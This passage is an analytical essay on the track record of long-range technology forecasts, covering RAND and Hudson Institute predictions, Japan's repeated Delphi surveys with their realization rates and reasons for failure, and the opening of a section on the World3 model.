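| Space | People land on the Moon and return | 1968 to 1970 | | 1969 |
| Space | Permanent base on the Moon | By 1984 | | No |
| Space | People land on Mars | 1985 to 2000 | | No |
| Space | Rocket transport to anywhere on Earth | 2000 | 1985 to never | No |
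| Weapons | Effective ground-launched defence against long-range missiles | By 1984 | | Only against small attacks |
| Population | 5.1 billion people | 2000 | | 6.1 billion |

Some of the correct forecasts were easy, because the contraceptive pill was already on sale and the United States had been funding a Moon landing since 1961. The gene forecast was much harder. A minority of the science panel objected that doctors would have to intervene in the embryo, which they could not reach. In 2000 French doctors reported avoiding this problem by taking bone marrow cells from infants with an inherited immune disorder, adding a working gene and putting the cells back. The panel also expected X-ray lasers between 1983 and 1986, and an American laboratory demonstrated one in 1984.

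In a later handbook chapter on the Delphi method, Gordon listed 13 of the science panel's forecasts as on target and three as big misses: fusion power, general immunization and weather control. The panel had expected 20 items to happen by 2000, so his list implies a success rate of at least 65 per cent. Mullins's 18 per cent covers a different set of RAND forecasts, but much of the gap must come from their different standards. Gordon was reviewing his own work, called the review cursory, and did not check the dates.

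### Population and war

The panel underestimated population growth, expecting the world to have 65 per cent more people in 2000 than in 1963, when the actual increase was nearly 100 per cent. The organisers noted at the time that the panel's figures were well below a straightforward extrapolation. The panel's starting birth and death rates implied growth of 1.7 per cent a year, and simply assuming that this rate would continue would have been more accurate. Over 37 years, it multiplies the population by 1.017^37 = 1.87, which gives about 5.8 billion.

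Part of the error came from pessimism about deaths. By 2000 the death rate was already below the range the panel expected for 2050. Most respondents thought food production and distribution would not improve fast enough for medicine to have its full effect, and a minority predicted famine.

Gordon and Helmer gave a population of about 8 billion for 2100, which the world reached in 2022. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short look back published by RAND, Bauman (2020) lists this among the clear misses and puts the error at about 80 years. The figure for 2000 is a fairer test, because Gordon and Helmer offered their picture of 2100 only as what thoughtful people found conceivable. Bauman is more lenient about some other forecasts. She attributes the control of gravity to a single panelist, although the panel's median answer was that it would happen by 2100. She is also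 lenient about the forecast that people would learn by having information recorded directly on the brain, noting that researchers have done something similar with mice.

In January 1964 the war panel's median estimate of the probability of another major war was 10 per cent within ten years and 20 per cent within 25. Members thought the most likely causes were the escalation of a political crisis (45 per cent) or of a smaller war (37 per cent), with surprise attack at only 7 per cent. No such war occurred, which is consistent with the panel's estimates but would be almost as consistent with an estimate of 5 per cent or 40 per cent, so the outcome is only weak evidence about the panel's calibration.

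### A hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 technical innovations, which runs from lasers and satellite television to human hibernation, is the most frequently checked part of *The Year 2000*. Albright asked eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate every item from 1 to 5. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) gives the scale as 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for one that might still happen, 4 for "just wrong", and 5 for "What were they thinking?" About 45 of the 100 items passed, which required an average rating of 2 or lower.

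The four best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, pervasive use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. The four worst were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, and use of nuclear explosives for excavation, mining and power.

Albright's scale mixes up whether something happened with whether it was a clever or foolish thing to predict. A judge who asked only whether the nuclear item had occurred might have given it partial credit, because by 1988 the Soviet Union had set off more than a hundred nuclear explosions for civilian purposes, including excavation and work on gas and oil fields. Albright's panel seems to have judged it as an idea, and few people now think it was a good one.

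### Why computing did better

Albright divided the list into nine fields. Forecasts about computers and communication were 80 per cent correct, and no other field did better than 50 per cent. The economist John Kay had already noticed the same pattern in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), which credits the Hudson Institute with surprisingly good forecasts of electronics but finds that very little else on its list had happened. There were no personal flying platforms, undersea colonies or artificial moons to light cities.

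Albright suggests Moore's law as a possible reason. Moore's law, first published in 1965, is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a steady rate. A field with such a regular trend might be easier to forecast than one that depends on occasional breakthroughs.

If Kahn and Wiener had relied on the trend, as this explanation supposes, they should have foreseen how cheap computing would become. Kay says they did not, and expected people to use terminals connected to a giant central computer. They were still right about many of the uses of computers. Moore's law may have made those forecasts come true, but it doesn't seem to have helped Kahn and Wiener make them.

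It was not obvious in 1967 which trends would last. The speed record for piloted aircraft had risen from about 50 kilometres an hour in 1903 to more than 7,000 in October 1967, when an American pilot set a record in the X-15 rocket plane. That record still stands. Someone who looked only at the trends for chips and aircraft would have had little reason to trust the chip trend more. According to Kay, this was a general problem, because a forecaster who projected the historical pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected far more than happened.

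The scoring rule also favoured computing, because it did not penalise early arrivals. A forecaster who badly underestimated the pace of progress could still get every item right, while one who overestimated it by as much would have items marked wrong. Kay thinks electronics was the one large area where extrapolation in 1966 would have underestimated progress. If so, some of the 80 per cent reflects how fast the field moved rather than how predictable it was.

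Some of the questions were probably easier too. Businesses were already buying computers in large numbers by 1967, and the first commercial communications satellite had been in orbit for two years. But this can't be the full explanation, because engineers had also tested nuclear excavation by then.

Moore's law explains why so much of what Kahn and Wiener hoped for in computing arrived on time, but it is a much weaker reason to think that forecasters can predict which field will next see such rapid, sustained improvement.

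### Three scores for one book

| Scorer | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | The 100 "very likely" innovations | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Mullins | 32 forecasts from the book | Arrival close to the forecast date, early or late | 38% |
| Leonard Richardson | 135 forecasts | One reader's verdict, with partial hits | 20%, or 36% with partial hits |

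Leonard Richardson, a programmer and writer, counted 27 hits and 22 partial hits among 135 items. His hit rate of 20 per cent is less than half of Albright's, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Richardson's items must include some from outside the list of 100. The book follows that list with 25 "less likely" possibilities and ten far-fetched ones, which would account for his total. If all of Richardson's hits came from the main list, his score there would be 27, or 49 with partial hits. Albright's 45 falls between these figures, so the two scorers may disagree mostly about how to treat partial hits.

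The effect of individual judges is easier to see in Albright's panel, where all eight people rated the same forecasts on the same scale. Muehlhauser reports that they differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most about specific items, such as direct satellite broadcasts, and least about loosely worded ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit or learning physical skills.

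All three scores are below 50 per cent despite the different samples and rules, so it seems safe to conclude that fewer than half of the forecasts held up. Choosing a figure between 20 and 45 per cent requires deciding how to give partial credit, and the book contains no guidance on that.

### How likely was "very likely"?

Whether 45 per cent is a poor result depends on what Kahn and Wiener claimed. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive before 2000, usually long before, and that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates".

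Muehlhauser considers two readings. They may have expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. Or they may have agreed with 90 to 95 of the estimates, each of which gave an innovation only a "great likelihood" of arriving, perhaps between 65 and 90 per cent. On the second reading, they still expected roughly 60 to 85 successes.

He prefers the stronger reading because of the shorter list that follows. Kahn and Wiener described its 25 "less likely" items as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If all 100 items on the main list were more likely than everything on the shorter one, each must have had a probability above 83 per cent.

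This may hold the authors to more precision than they intended. They allowed themselves a factor of five in either direction, so they probably didn't check the lists for overlap. Muehlhauser himself finds it hard to imagine that they expected so many radical and specific innovations. Even on the milder reading, though, they fall at least 15 successes short. More than half the items on the list failed, which is hard to reconcile with any natural meaning of "very likely".

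Muehlhauser compares this with experiments in which untrained people answered general-knowledge questions. On medium and hard questions, people who said they were 90 per cent sure were right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. Kahn and Wiener did much worse, though they were answering harder questions. Their mistakes were also connected, since one wrong belief about the general pace of progress could make dozens of their forecasts wrong.

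### Misses that were mainly technical

A missed forecast is probably a technical error if people had the money and permission to keep trying and still failed. Weather control is an example. From 1962 to 1983, the US government tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding clouds. It stopped after researchers found they couldn't distinguish the effects of seeding from natural changes. A treaty banned hostile uses of weather modification in 1978, which might partly excuse RAND's forecast that armies would be able to manipulate the weather by 2000. But the treaty didn't ban civilian work, and civilian programmes have achieved little more than some extra rain or snow from suitable clouds.

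A background shift only partly explains why missile defence fell short. In a 1972 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences to two sites each, and the one American site closed in 1976. But the United States left the treaty in 2002 and has spent heavily since then, and it still has no reliable defence against a large attack. The attacker's ability to add cheap decoys and extra warheads is at least as important a reason as the treaty.

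No background change readily explains the main misses in medicine. A lack of money certainly doesn't, because the budget of the US National Institutes of Health roughly tripled after inflation between 1964 and 2000. Stricter drug regulation is a better candidate because it made new medicines slower and more expensive to develop, but the United States had passed its most important drug law of the period in 1962, before the RAND panel met. Regulation can also only delay products that have already been invented, and nobody had a general vaccine to submit for approval.

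Politics and budgets are unlikely to have prevented researchers from making a vaccine against viruses and bacteria in general, because researchers have not managed to make one even against HIV, despite urgent demand and large funding. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years, but more than forty years later there is still no effective one.

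The immunization forecast missed partly because its wording was vague. During the survey, the organisers told the science panel that most members expected extensive immunization, "though not necessarily universal". The summary of the world in 2000 omitted this qualification, so the panel's opinion was more accurate than the published forecast.

The forecast of human hibernation also seems to have been a technical error. Doctors can cool patients by a few degrees for a day or so, but no one knows how to keep a person dormant for months. The forecast of effective weight control was mostly wrong about timing. Kay listed it in 1998 among the things that had not happened and wished the Hudson Institute had been right. Drugs that reduce appetite and produce large weight losses came into wide use in the 2020s, about twenty years late.

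One of RAND's respondents complained at the time of a feeling among scientists that "hardly anything is beyond us" once they have stated a problem precisely. A panel with 51 engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians may have been especially prone to this feeling when it turned to biology. This explanation is plausible, but it can't explain everything, because the same panel was right about gene therapy.

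### Misses that had other causes

Some technologies worked but did not spread. American engineers had shown by 1962 that a nuclear explosion could dig an enormous hole, but fear of fallout, a ban on tests that spread it across borders, and the availability of ordinary explosives ended the American programme. The giant supersonic airliners that Kahn and Wiener forecast did not spread either. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, so the basic engineering was sound. But Congress cancelled the larger American aircraft in 1971, many countries banned supersonic flights over land because of the noise, and the price of fuel rose. These are background shifts. On Kay's account, so was the failure of automated grocery stores, which he called technically feasible but unwanted.

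Ocean farming is closer to a technology that was overtaken, in this case by better farming on land. RAND's summary for 2000 included large-scale farming of the sea, and the underlying survey item specified that it would produce at least 20 per cent of the world's food. The sea still supplies only a few per cent of the calories people eat. Better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation more than doubled cereal yields on land between the early 1960s and 2000, so there was much less need to farm the sea.

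Rocket transport is harder to classify. Time predicted in 1966 that rockets would be able to reach any place on Earth in 40 minutes. RAND's space panel was less certain, and at least a quarter of its answers were "never". Jets had already cut most long journeys to less than a day, and few people would have paid for a rocket launch to save the remaining hours. Rockets were also far too unreliable to carry ordinary passengers, so the forecast might have failed even if demand had been strong.

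### The Moon and Mars

RAND's most conspicuous misses were in space, and the usual explanation is that the United States cut funding. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 per cent in 1966 to about 1 per cent in 1975. The agency cancelled its last three planned Moon landings and stopped building its Moon rocket. Gordon and Helmer noticed that the space panel agreed unusually closely about the next 15 years, and they attributed this to a firm timetable that its members expected to keep. The panel's main assumption was therefore that governments would continue to fund the timetable.

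This explains the missing lunar base fairly well. NASA had a working rocket and lander and had begun to study longer stays. Nuclear rockets are an even clearer case. RAND's summary for 1984 predicted that they would become available, and American engineers ran successful ground tests of the reactors before the government ended the programme in 1973.

A crewed Mars landing is more doubtful. In 1969 a US government task group proposed one as early as the 1980s, and President Nixon declined to fund it. That decision was enough to make the forecast fail, but the date may have been unrealistic even with funding. The crew would have to live away from Earth for two years or more, whereas the longest single spaceflight so far lasted 14 months. The heaviest vehicle to land safely on Mars weighed about a tonne, and a lander for people would weigh many times that.

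Experts in a later Delphi survey made the same mistake, predicting people on Mars by 2020, even though Apollo was over and they knew how little governments had spent on human exploration since the 1970s. They must have expected either more money or easier engineering than there turned out to be. In its review of the survey, the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, calls Mars "vastly harder" to reach than the Moon, but gives more weight to the lack of a political force or a billionaire determined to go.

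RAND's space panel as a whole expected people to be making rocket fuel on the Moon by about 1990. A minority thought it would take at least 50 years, because carrying the machinery there would be prohibitively expensive. This objection belongs to both classes of error, because the cost depends on the engineering and the willingness to pay it depends on politics.

Robots weakened the case for spending money on sending people to Mars. American landers reached the planet in 1976, and rovers have since explored it for years at a time. In his handbook chapter, Gordon uses a crewed Mars landing as his worked example of a Delphi question. He imagines an expert who justifies a late date by saying that robots can do everything people could do there.

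## National foresight surveys in Japan and other countries

Japan's government has run a Delphi survey about the next 30 years roughly every five years since 1971, whereas most forecasters of the 1960s and 1970s published only once. Since about 1990 it has also had experts judge the old forecasts and record a reason for each failure. These reasons are the most direct evidence on whether long-range forecasts fail because of technical errors or changes in background conditions, although the judges were not neutral.

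### Why Japan kept going

Japan borrowed the Delphi method from the United States while its economy was still catching up. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, writes that officials thought the country lacked a strategy for science and technology, and hoped that a shared view of the future would guide industry. In most other countries, forecasting fell out of favour in the 1970s because forecasters had not foreseen the oil shock. The shock hit Japan hard, since it has few natural resources, but its officials concluded that such an unpredictable future made it necessary to update their forecasts regularly.

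Each item in a survey, called a topic, is a short statement such as "development of an HIV vaccine". Committees of specialists write the topics, and the respondents estimate how important each one is and when it will be realized. The forecast date is the median answer after two rounds.

| Survey | Published | Looks ahead to | Topics | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1971 | 2000 | 644 | 2,482 |
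| Second | 1977 | 2005 | 656 | 1,316 |
| Third | 1982 | 2010 | 800 | 1,727 |
| Fourth | 1987 | 2015 | 1,071 | 2,007 |
| Fifth | 1992 | 2020 | 1,149 | 2,385 |

Some of the respondents were not specialists in the topics they answered questions on. After analysing the fifth survey, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997) concluded in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* that groups made up only of experts would give more reliable results. In *Outlook for Japanese and German Future Technology*, the survey's organisers and their German partners (Kuwahara, Yuasa and colleagues, 1994) warned that people who work on a technology tend to be optimistic about it, and wanted well-informed outsiders to answer too. Neither group could test its view against outcomes, because most of the forecast dates were still in the future.

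### What "70 per cent realized" means

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), a government body, has run the surveys since the fifth. For its ninth survey, in 2009, it set up twelve panels with 135 members in total. The panels wrote the new topics and judged the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys. They discussed each old topic until they agreed whether it had been fully realized, partly realized or not realized.

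Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that about 70 per cent of the topics had been realized at least in part. NISTEP's *The 9th Delphi Survey* (2010) gives the rates for the five surveys, in order, as 72, 69, 74, 69 and 69 per cent. Cuhls quotes earlier, slightly lower scores of 69, 68, 73 and 66 per cent for the first four surveys.

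These rates are about twice the 35 per cent that Mullins found for her sample, but the Japanese test was much easier. The panels did not compare the forecast year with the actual year because, as Yokoo explains, it is often hard to say exactly when a topic was realized. A topic forecast for 1980 but realized in 2005 therefore counts as a success.

The category "partly realized" is also very broad. The panels could use it if one of several things in a topic had happened, if some of the required content had been achieved, or if the wording was loose enough to support either verdict. In 1992, for example, experts forecast that by 2016 people would help balance the earth's heat budget by using natural energy, producing less waste heat and limiting heat build-up in the atmosphere. The panels judged this partly realized in 2009, although greenhouse gases in the air were still increasing every year.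 They gave the same verdict on a topic that required scientists to work out how individuals age and use that knowledge in anti-ageing treatments.

The panels sometimes judged similar topics differently. The 1971 survey forecast a comprehensive traffic control system for cities of more than a million people. The 1982 survey forecast that a similar system would be in wide use in cities of more than half a million, which seems harder to achieve. Yet the panels judged the 1982 topic partly realized and the 1971 topic not realized.

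Two of NISTEP's counting rules also favoured success. The panels kept every "realized" verdict from a previous assessment in 2004 and reconsidered only the other topics, so the number of full successes could rise but not fall. NISTEP also left out topics with a forecast date of 2010 or later unless they had already been realized. It was reasonable not to count these topics as failures before their forecast dates had passed, but the rule meant that they could only add successes to the total.

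This second rule made little difference to the early surveys. NISTEP counted 615 of the 644 topics from 1971, so even if none of the others had been realized, including them would only lower the rate from 72 to 69 per cent. The effect on the fifth survey may be much larger. In life science, 46 of its topics, nearly half, had dates of 2010 or later. The panels judged that 29 of these had already been realized at least in part, so NISTEP counted the 29 as successes and excluded the other 17.

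### Differences between fields

The panels' verdicts varied a great deal by field. The table gives percentages for some of the fields in the second and third surveys.

| Field | 1977: fully realized | 1977: fully or partly | 1982: fully realized | 1982: fully or partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment (with safety in 1982) | 21 | 88 | 23 | 93 |
| Health and medicine | 18 | 74 | 16 | 80 |
| Life science | 22 | 74 | 19 | 79 |
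| Information (with communication and electronics in 1982) | 48 | 75 | 51 | 79 |
| Space | 41 | 69 | 42 | 81 |
| Transport | 19 | 56 | 20 | 55 |
| Energy (with minerals and water in 1982) | 22 | 31 | 22 | 53 |
| All topics | 29 | 69 | 25 | 74 |

Yokoo says that the fields closest to human life, such as medicine and the environment, did well and that energy and transport did badly. This is true only if partial successes count. Environment and energy had almost the same share of full successes in both surveys, so the large gap between them comes entirely from topics that the panels judged partly realized. Environmental topics may be easier to realize in part, since a country can benefit from adopting some of a recycling scheme but not from building part of a fusion reactor.

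By the stricter measure, information technology clearly did best, with about half of its topics fully realized. Albright's panel found the same pattern in the Hudson Institute's forecasts. The Japanese result is useful confirmation because different people made and judged the forecasts, but it has the same weakness, since neither scoring rule penalized a forecast when the technology arrived earlier than predicted.

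NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010), an English summary of the ninth survey, attributes the low realization rates in energy and transport to the large role of systematic planning in these fields. It concludes that bigger plans need more frequent review. Realization rates were generally higher for topics that experts expected soon and usually lower for topics they thought unimportant, though some of the latter in information technology were realized anyway.

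### Fewer full successes

The rates above are hard to compare because the first survey's forecasts had nearly four decades to come true by 2009, while the fifth's had less than two. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* addresses this by using assessments made about 20 years after each survey. The institute is a Japanese research body that has long helped to run the surveys.

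| Survey | Assessed in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The share of full successes fell with each survey, from 28 per cent to 10 per cent. The organisers were also asking harder questions, which could explain most or all of the decline. About 24 per cent of the topics in the first survey had early forecast dates, compared with under 2 per cent in the fifth. If all the early topics in the first survey were fully realized, they would account for 24 of its 28 percentage points. Only about 5 per cent of its remaining topics would have been full successes, a lower rate than in the fifth survey. The true figure for those topics is probably higher, because some of the early topics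 must have failed.

The institute also attributes the decline to a change in the topics. From the third survey onwards, more of them were about a technology coming into wide use and fewer about its development. Wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to assess, so the judges often chose "partly realized". But the share of topics about wide use rose from 19 per cent in the first survey to 27 per cent in the fifth, which seems too small a change to explain much of the decline.

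The second survey is an exception. Assessors judged 84 per cent of its topics at least partly realized in 1994, but only 69 per cent in 2009. Technologies rarely disappear once they work, so the earlier assessors must have been more lenient or have counted a different set of topics. This 15-point difference between assessments of the same survey is three times the largest difference between any two of the five surveys in 2009, so small differences in these rates are unreliable.

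### Why topics failed

For each unrealized topic, the panels chose from five main reasons: technical problems, social problems, cost, the arrival of an alternative technology, and low need. Technical problems correspond to technical errors, social problems and low need mostly to background shifts, and the arrival of an alternative to overtaken technologies. Cost could be a technical error or a background shift, as the desalination example showed.

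Yokoo reports that technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall. In medicine and health care, they accounted for more than 75 per cent of failures in all five surveys. Cost was another major reason in energy, transport, construction, space and ocean technology, and in some cases the most common one.

Social problems and low need were more common reasons for missed forecasts in the first two surveys than in later ones, and the share of technical problems then rose with each survey. This shift occurred at least partly because the questions changed. The early surveys included many topics with a social side, such as leisure and urban life, and later organisers added more basic science. The shift therefore does not show that society became easier to predict.

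Alternative technologies mattered most in communication, where they accounted for about 30 per cent of the unrealized topics in the fourth and fifth surveys. The English version of Yokoo's article seems to apply this figure to all unrealized topics, but in the Japanese original (2010) it clearly refers only to communication.

Yokoo also lists 13 of the most important topics from the fifth survey that experts had expected to be realized by 2009 but that were still unrealized. The panels blamed technical difficulty alone for seven of them, including a treatment to stop cancer spreading and industrial use of superconductors that work at room temperature. They blamed social problems for two, and cost, an alternative technology and low need for one each. The last was a rise in the average five-year survival rate for cancer from 50 to over 70 per cent, which they thought had not happened for a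 combination of technical, social and cost reasons.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts foresee technology well and that their forecasts fail mainly because of politics and markets. Medicine suggests when each kind of error is likely to dominate. People wanted to cure cancer in 1971 and still do, so a cancer forecast is more likely to fail because the science is difficult than because demand is lacking. Demand for a new kind of power plant, however, depends on the price of fuel, which can halve or double while engineers are still building the first one.

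The coded reasons also have weaknesses. In 1987, experts forecast that electronic newspapers, sent to subscribers by satellite or terrestrial broadcast, would be in wide use by 2001. The panels attributed the failure to low need, but people did want to read news on screens and got it over the internet, so "alternative technology" seems at least as good an explanation. Low need is more convincing for the 1982 forecast that better farming would raise rice yields by half, because Japan already grew more rice than it needed and was paying farmers to plant less.

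"Cost" is an even less informative explanation. The panels used it for deep-sea mining and for power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. Both would have been more attractive if metals and oil had become as scarce as many people feared in the 1970s and 1980s, so background shifts probably explain some of these failures.

The judges' backgrounds may also have affected the results. Most were researchers and engineers, and some worked for the organisations responsible for the technology. NISTEP lists energy panel members from Tokyo Electric Power, Tokyo Gas, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. If the judges preferred to blame public opposition or cost, the true share of technical errors is even higher than the panels reported. On the other hand, engineers may notice technical obstacles more readily than political ones.

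Finally, in at least two later surveys, the eighth (2005) and ninth, NISTEP told respondents to assume that the next 30 years would bring no world war and no natural disaster large enough to overturn the economy and society. A year after NISTEP published the ninth survey, an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant, and Japan shut down all its reactors for a time. Anyone who scores that survey's nuclear forecasts will have to decide whether the disaster was large enough to break that assumption.

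### A vaccine, a burial site and a telephone network

Three topics from the 1992 survey show what the codes mean in practice.

The experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. That year, the first large trial of one found that it gave no protection. The panels classed this as a technical failure, and the lack of success since then, despite a long and well-funded search, supports their judgment. Drugs have met some of the need instead. Some now keep people with HIV alive for decades, and others can prevent infection. The panels could have counted the topic as realized if it had been "HIV is no longer a death sentence for people who can get treatment".

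The second topic was practical use of a technology for disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste, which the experts expected by 2009. The panels attributed its failure to a social problem. Engineers had a plausible method, sealing the waste in glass and metal and burying it deep underground, and Finland has since built a repository of this general kind. The Japanese government began looking for a willing host in 2002. The town of Toyo applied in 2007 but withdrew within months after local opposition, and Japan still has no site.

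From the eighth survey onwards, NISTEP asked experts when a technology would work somewhere in the world and, separately, when Japanese society would use it. For burial of high-level waste, the second date was 2032, about 12 years after the first. In the ninth survey, a similar topic had dates of 2025 and 2034. The experts had learned to allow for a long social delay, but they had also postponed the technical date, so they saw the problem as partly technical. One respondent to the ninth survey wrote that burial under one's own feet would be a little frightening, and another wrote that it would not happen in Japan because the effects of earthquakes were too hard to assess.

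The third topic was an international ISDN network covering almost every country by 2004. ISDN carried voice and data digitally over ordinary telephone lines. Japan and several European countries installed it widely, but the internet and faster connections removed the need for a worldwide network. The panels correctly recorded that the network was not built because an alternative technology had emerged.

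Whether a topic fails in this way depends heavily on how the experts worded it. In 1982 they had forecast an international data network that would cover almost every country and connect directly to Japan's own, and Yokoo counts that topic as realized. The other forecast was for much the same thing, but it specified the equipment as well as what the network would do. Other overtaken topics have the same flaw. For example, the 1992 survey forecast wide use of car navigation devices based on optical-fibre gyroscopes, but drivers got satellite navigation instead.

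The solar cell topics are similar, although the expert panels classed the failure as technical. The fourth and fifth surveys forecast large cells of amorphous silicon, a cheap thin-film material, that would convert more than 20 per cent of sunlight into electricity. No one has made such cells, but ordinary crystalline silicon cells have since passed 20 per cent and become so cheap that few people need amorphous ones. In the ninth survey, NISTEP's panel dropped amorphous silicon from the topic and asked only about cheap, large thin-film cells.

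### Dates that moved and dates that were too late

For some topics, the forecast date moved back with each survey. Each group of experts thought a way to prevent cancer from spreading was roughly 15 to 20 years away. The forecast date was 1993 in the 1977 survey, 1999 or 2003 in the 1982 survey, 2002 or 2005 in the 1987 survey, and 2007 or 2011 in the 1992 survey. The last three of these surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug for this to be developed by 2023 and to be in general use by 2032.

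These repeated topics also affect the overall rates. The panels counted the cancer topic as a new failure in each survey and repeatedly counted similar topics about network services as successes. The 4,320 topics therefore provide far fewer than 4,320 separate tests of foresight.

Experts could also be too pessimistic, and the best-known case is cloning. In the sixth survey, they expected a technique for cloning livestock from ordinary body cells to arrive in 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when Scottish researchers announced that Dolly, a sheep cloned from such a cell, had been born seven months earlier.

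This mistake looks a little less bad in Japanese, where the question was when the technique would be in practical use. Cloning a single sheep does not count as practical use. But companies were cloning cattle for breeders within a few years, so the forecast was still too late by a decade or more. The experts of 1971 had done better, expecting a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, even though nobody in 1971 had come close to cloning a mammal from an adult.

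Yokoo warns against giving the 1971 group much credit, because their date may mean only that about half of them thought cloning possible in the long run. She blames the Delphi method for the miss in 1997. The organisers report the median, so a minority who expect a breakthrough have almost no effect on the result. The criticism is fair, but another method might not have done better, since very few people outside the Scottish laboratory knew about Dolly.

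Cloning was one of many life science topics that arrived early. Of the life science topics with dates of 2010 or later, 29 (63 per cent) arrived early. Experts also gave many late dates in energy and space, but only one or two topics in each of those fields arrived early. Among 13 topics from the fifth survey that were more than five years early, nine were in life science or medicine, including gene therapy for many inherited diseases and a direct connection between a brain and a computer.

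However, all 13 were only partly realized, so the panels' leniency may account for some of this apparent speed. Medicine had many early arrivals even though technical problems caused most of its failures, perhaps because progress in biology depends on discoveries that are hard to foresee. Experts who do not know which problems will turn out to be easy may give them all similar dates, which will be too late for some and too early for others. Yokoo thinks experts had come to assume that anything in the life sciences must take a long time, and regards that habit as dangerous.

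### Forecasts that changed the outcome

Cuhls rejects counting successes and calls direct evaluations of the predictions "nonsense". In her view, the purpose of a survey is to help people choose a future, so the realization rate measures the wrong thing. She gives the fax machine as an example. In 1972, after the first survey, Japanese ministries sent companies a clear signal to back fax. Japanese firms later dominated the market, so the forecast may have helped bring about the outcome it predicted. A forecast can also fail because officials read it and decide to stop funding the technology, in which case the survey has still helped them choose.

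Cuhls has managed foresight projects for decades and has an interest in defending them, but her point about causes is sound. A forecast in a government survey may come true because the experts understood the technology or because the government paid for what they had recommended, and the realization rate does not show which. The same doubt applies to NASA's good record in Mullins's study.

Government support probably does not explain most of the successes, though. If it did, the fields that depend most on public planning should have done best, but two of them, energy and transport, did worst. Experts had the highest rate of full success in information technology, where businesses and consumers had far more influence. Japan's ministries also backed many projects that came to little.

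### A second check

NISTEP later commissioned another assessment, which covers surveys from the 1990s and early 2000s. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) assesses 1,596 topics. Of these, 1,065 came from the seventh survey, 384 appeared only in the sixth, and 147 were topics from the fifth that the 2009 panels had judged unrealized.

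The method was stricter than in 2009. The researchers first looked for public evidence, such as press releases and news reports, that each topic had been realized. They then sent the doubtful topics to a network of experts and had experienced forecasters review the judgements. They again found that about 70 per cent of the topics had been realized at least in part.

The 147 leftover topics complicate the comparison because they were included after already failing once. The rate for the sixth and seventh surveys alone would be about 77 per cent if none of these topics had been realized since 2009, and about 67 per cent if all had. Both figures are close to the earlier result, even though the researchers had to look for evidence. But they kept the generous definition of partial success, which included topics that had come about "to some extent" under an unclear definition, so the second check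 does not remove the main doubt about the first.

The researchers recorded reasons for failure in much the same categories as the 2009 panels, but the institute's summary does not report how often each applied. *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T* (Kurogi and Yokoo, 2023) is NISTEP's own report on how topics from the surveys had fared after 20 years. The series continues, and the twelfth survey extends to 2055.

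### Germany, Britain and South Korea

In the early 1990s, other governments took up the Japanese approach. Germany's research ministry published a Delphi survey in 1993, closely modelled on Japan's fifth. South Korea held its first national exercise in 1993 and Britain held its first in 1994, according to a chronology from the Canon Institute for Global Studies in Tokyo (CIGS, 2024). The British programme combined a Delphi survey with other methods.

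The German survey had a mixed reception. According to Kuwahara and colleagues, some critics thought that cultural differences, such as the greater freedom of German scientists, made Delphi suitable for Japan but not for Europe. But when the Japanese and German teams compared their results, they found that experts in the two countries broadly agreed on which technologies were important and when they would arrive.

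This agreement is not evidence that the dates were right, because the experts read the same journals and knew the same laboratories, so they were likely to make the same mistakes. Many of the Japanese verdicts also apply to the German survey, at least for topics that do not depend on conditions in one country, such as an HIV vaccine, which Germany also lacks.

No published assessment of the German or British surveys seems to go through the topics one by one and give reasons for the failures, as the Japanese panels did. Yokoo wrote in 2010 that only Japan could make such an assessment, because no other country had run these surveys without a break. Cuhls notes that Germany ran a second survey in cooperation with Japan's sixth and published a separate report on it in 1998. But that was only five years after the first German survey, too soon to judge forecasts that reached about 30 years ahead.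 South Korea has repeated its survey about every five years, so it is best placed to build a second record of this kind.

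## The Club of Rome's world model against fifty years of data

The main forecasts in *The Limits to Growth* come from a single computer model, World3, in which every quantity affects the others. Assessors therefore cannot mark them one topic at a time, as they could with Japan's forecasts, so researchers have compared the model's curves with the data. The match has been good for most of the past fifty years. But growth was the easy part to forecast, and the model's famous downturn is only now due.

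### How World3 works

Meadows and colleagues connected five quantities in World3, including population and pollution, through roughly a hundred causal links. All five are world totals or averages, so the model contains no countries, trade or migration. It uses one imaginary resource to represent all minerals and fuels, and one pollutant to represent all long-lived substances that spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides.

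Two loops produce growth. People have children, who grow up and have children of their own, and factories make the machines that go into new factories. Other loops, like the one between population and food, hold growth back. More industry means more pollution, which in time shortens lives and reduces harvests. Industry also uses up the best ores and fuels, so miners need more and more capital to extract the next tonne.

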